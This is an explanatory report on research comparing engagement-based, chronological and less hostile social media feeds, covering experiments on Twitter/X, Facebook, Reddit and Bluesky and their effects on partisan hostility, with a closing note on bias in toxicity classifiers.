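Even perfectly corrected logs record only what people do. An angry reply and a grateful one both count as a reply, and someone who reads a post and learns from it may leave no trace. Facebook once changed its ranking to favour comments and reactions, hoping to bring people closer together. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about the opposing political side attracted especially many of both, above all "angry" reactions. Platforms also have a reason to tolerate this, because most of their revenue comes from advertising, which depends on keeping users' attention (ProMarket, 2025).

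Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement differs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person, the top ten from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from.

The team measured each difference in standard deviations (SD). If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD would mean that a random tweet from the first feed would score higher than a random one from the second about 57% of the time.

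| What participants rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

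Overall, the engagement feed was slightly better than the chronological one at showing people the tweets they said they wanted, but for political tweets it was worse. Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement feed kept people on the platform longer, so time spent appears to be a poor substitute for asking people what they want, at least for political tweets.

The team then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. Participants saw fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side. A ranker trained on stated preferences might give people a more pleasant feed that shows them less disagreement. When the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, hostility fell a great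 deal and the feed still included tweets from the other side.

These preference feeds were drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them selected by the engagement ranker, so a platform with millions of posts could get different results. The platform would also have to predict most preferences from a small number of survey answers, because users click often but seldom answer surveys.

### Experiments with less hostile feeds

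Another approach is to keep the engagement ranker and move hostile posts down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this without X's help. Their browser extension intercepted the feed, and a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the feed.

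The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary feeds and then seven of changed ones. In one group of 727 people, half had hostile posts moved down in their feeds and saw 91% fewer of those posts than the other half. In another group of 529, half saw more hostile posts than usual. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that the team chose not to remove any posts because it was concerned about censorship.

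Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The uncertainty is large (the 95% confidence interval for the first result is 0.15 to 4.06), but the results are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while using X, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

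The 2024 draft found no significant change in engagement, but the version that *Science* published in 2025 found some decline, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. People shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw. In the draft, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts as a whole got more than other posts. A system that ranks by engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political ones.

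#### Five rankers over six months

A much larger experiment tested whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants saw either their ordinary feeds or feeds arranged by one of five new rankers. Some rankers promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, one also moved toxic posts down, and another added articles from 95 reliable news sources.

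Taken together, the rankers reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD, a very small effect. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. This was one of ten outcomes the team chose in advance, and if none of the ten had really changed, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%. But hostility fell with all five rankers, and Piccardi's team had found a similar effect, so the result is probably real.

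Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and the team does not know why. Users rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The news articles produced the largest fall in hostility (0.044 SD) but also the largest fall in users' ratings (0.068 SD). The ranker that promoted constructive posts and moved toxic ones down reduced hostility almost as much (0.042 SD), with no significant fall in users' ratings.

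The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. A platform that adopted such a ranker for everyone might see larger effects, because writers would also have less reason to be hostile. However, earlier experiments that gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds found no effect on polarisation, so switching off engagement ranking may not be enough.

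#### A wider range of voices

Bluesky lets outside researchers build whole feeds rather than rearrange existing ones. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran on Bluesky with 2,000 American users. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, which the team called "diversified", limited the reach of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear, and favoured constructive ones.

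The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the diversified feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Since a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, a feed that draws on more people can also contain less abuse. But the team changed three things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the wider range of voices. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

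All of these feeds use a classifier to decide which posts are hostile or constructive, and mistakes in its training labels carry over into the ranking. The six-month experiment that moved toxic posts down used Perspective, which has rated text in African American English as more toxic than human raters did. People who write in African American English would lose readers without receiving a removal notice they could appeal.
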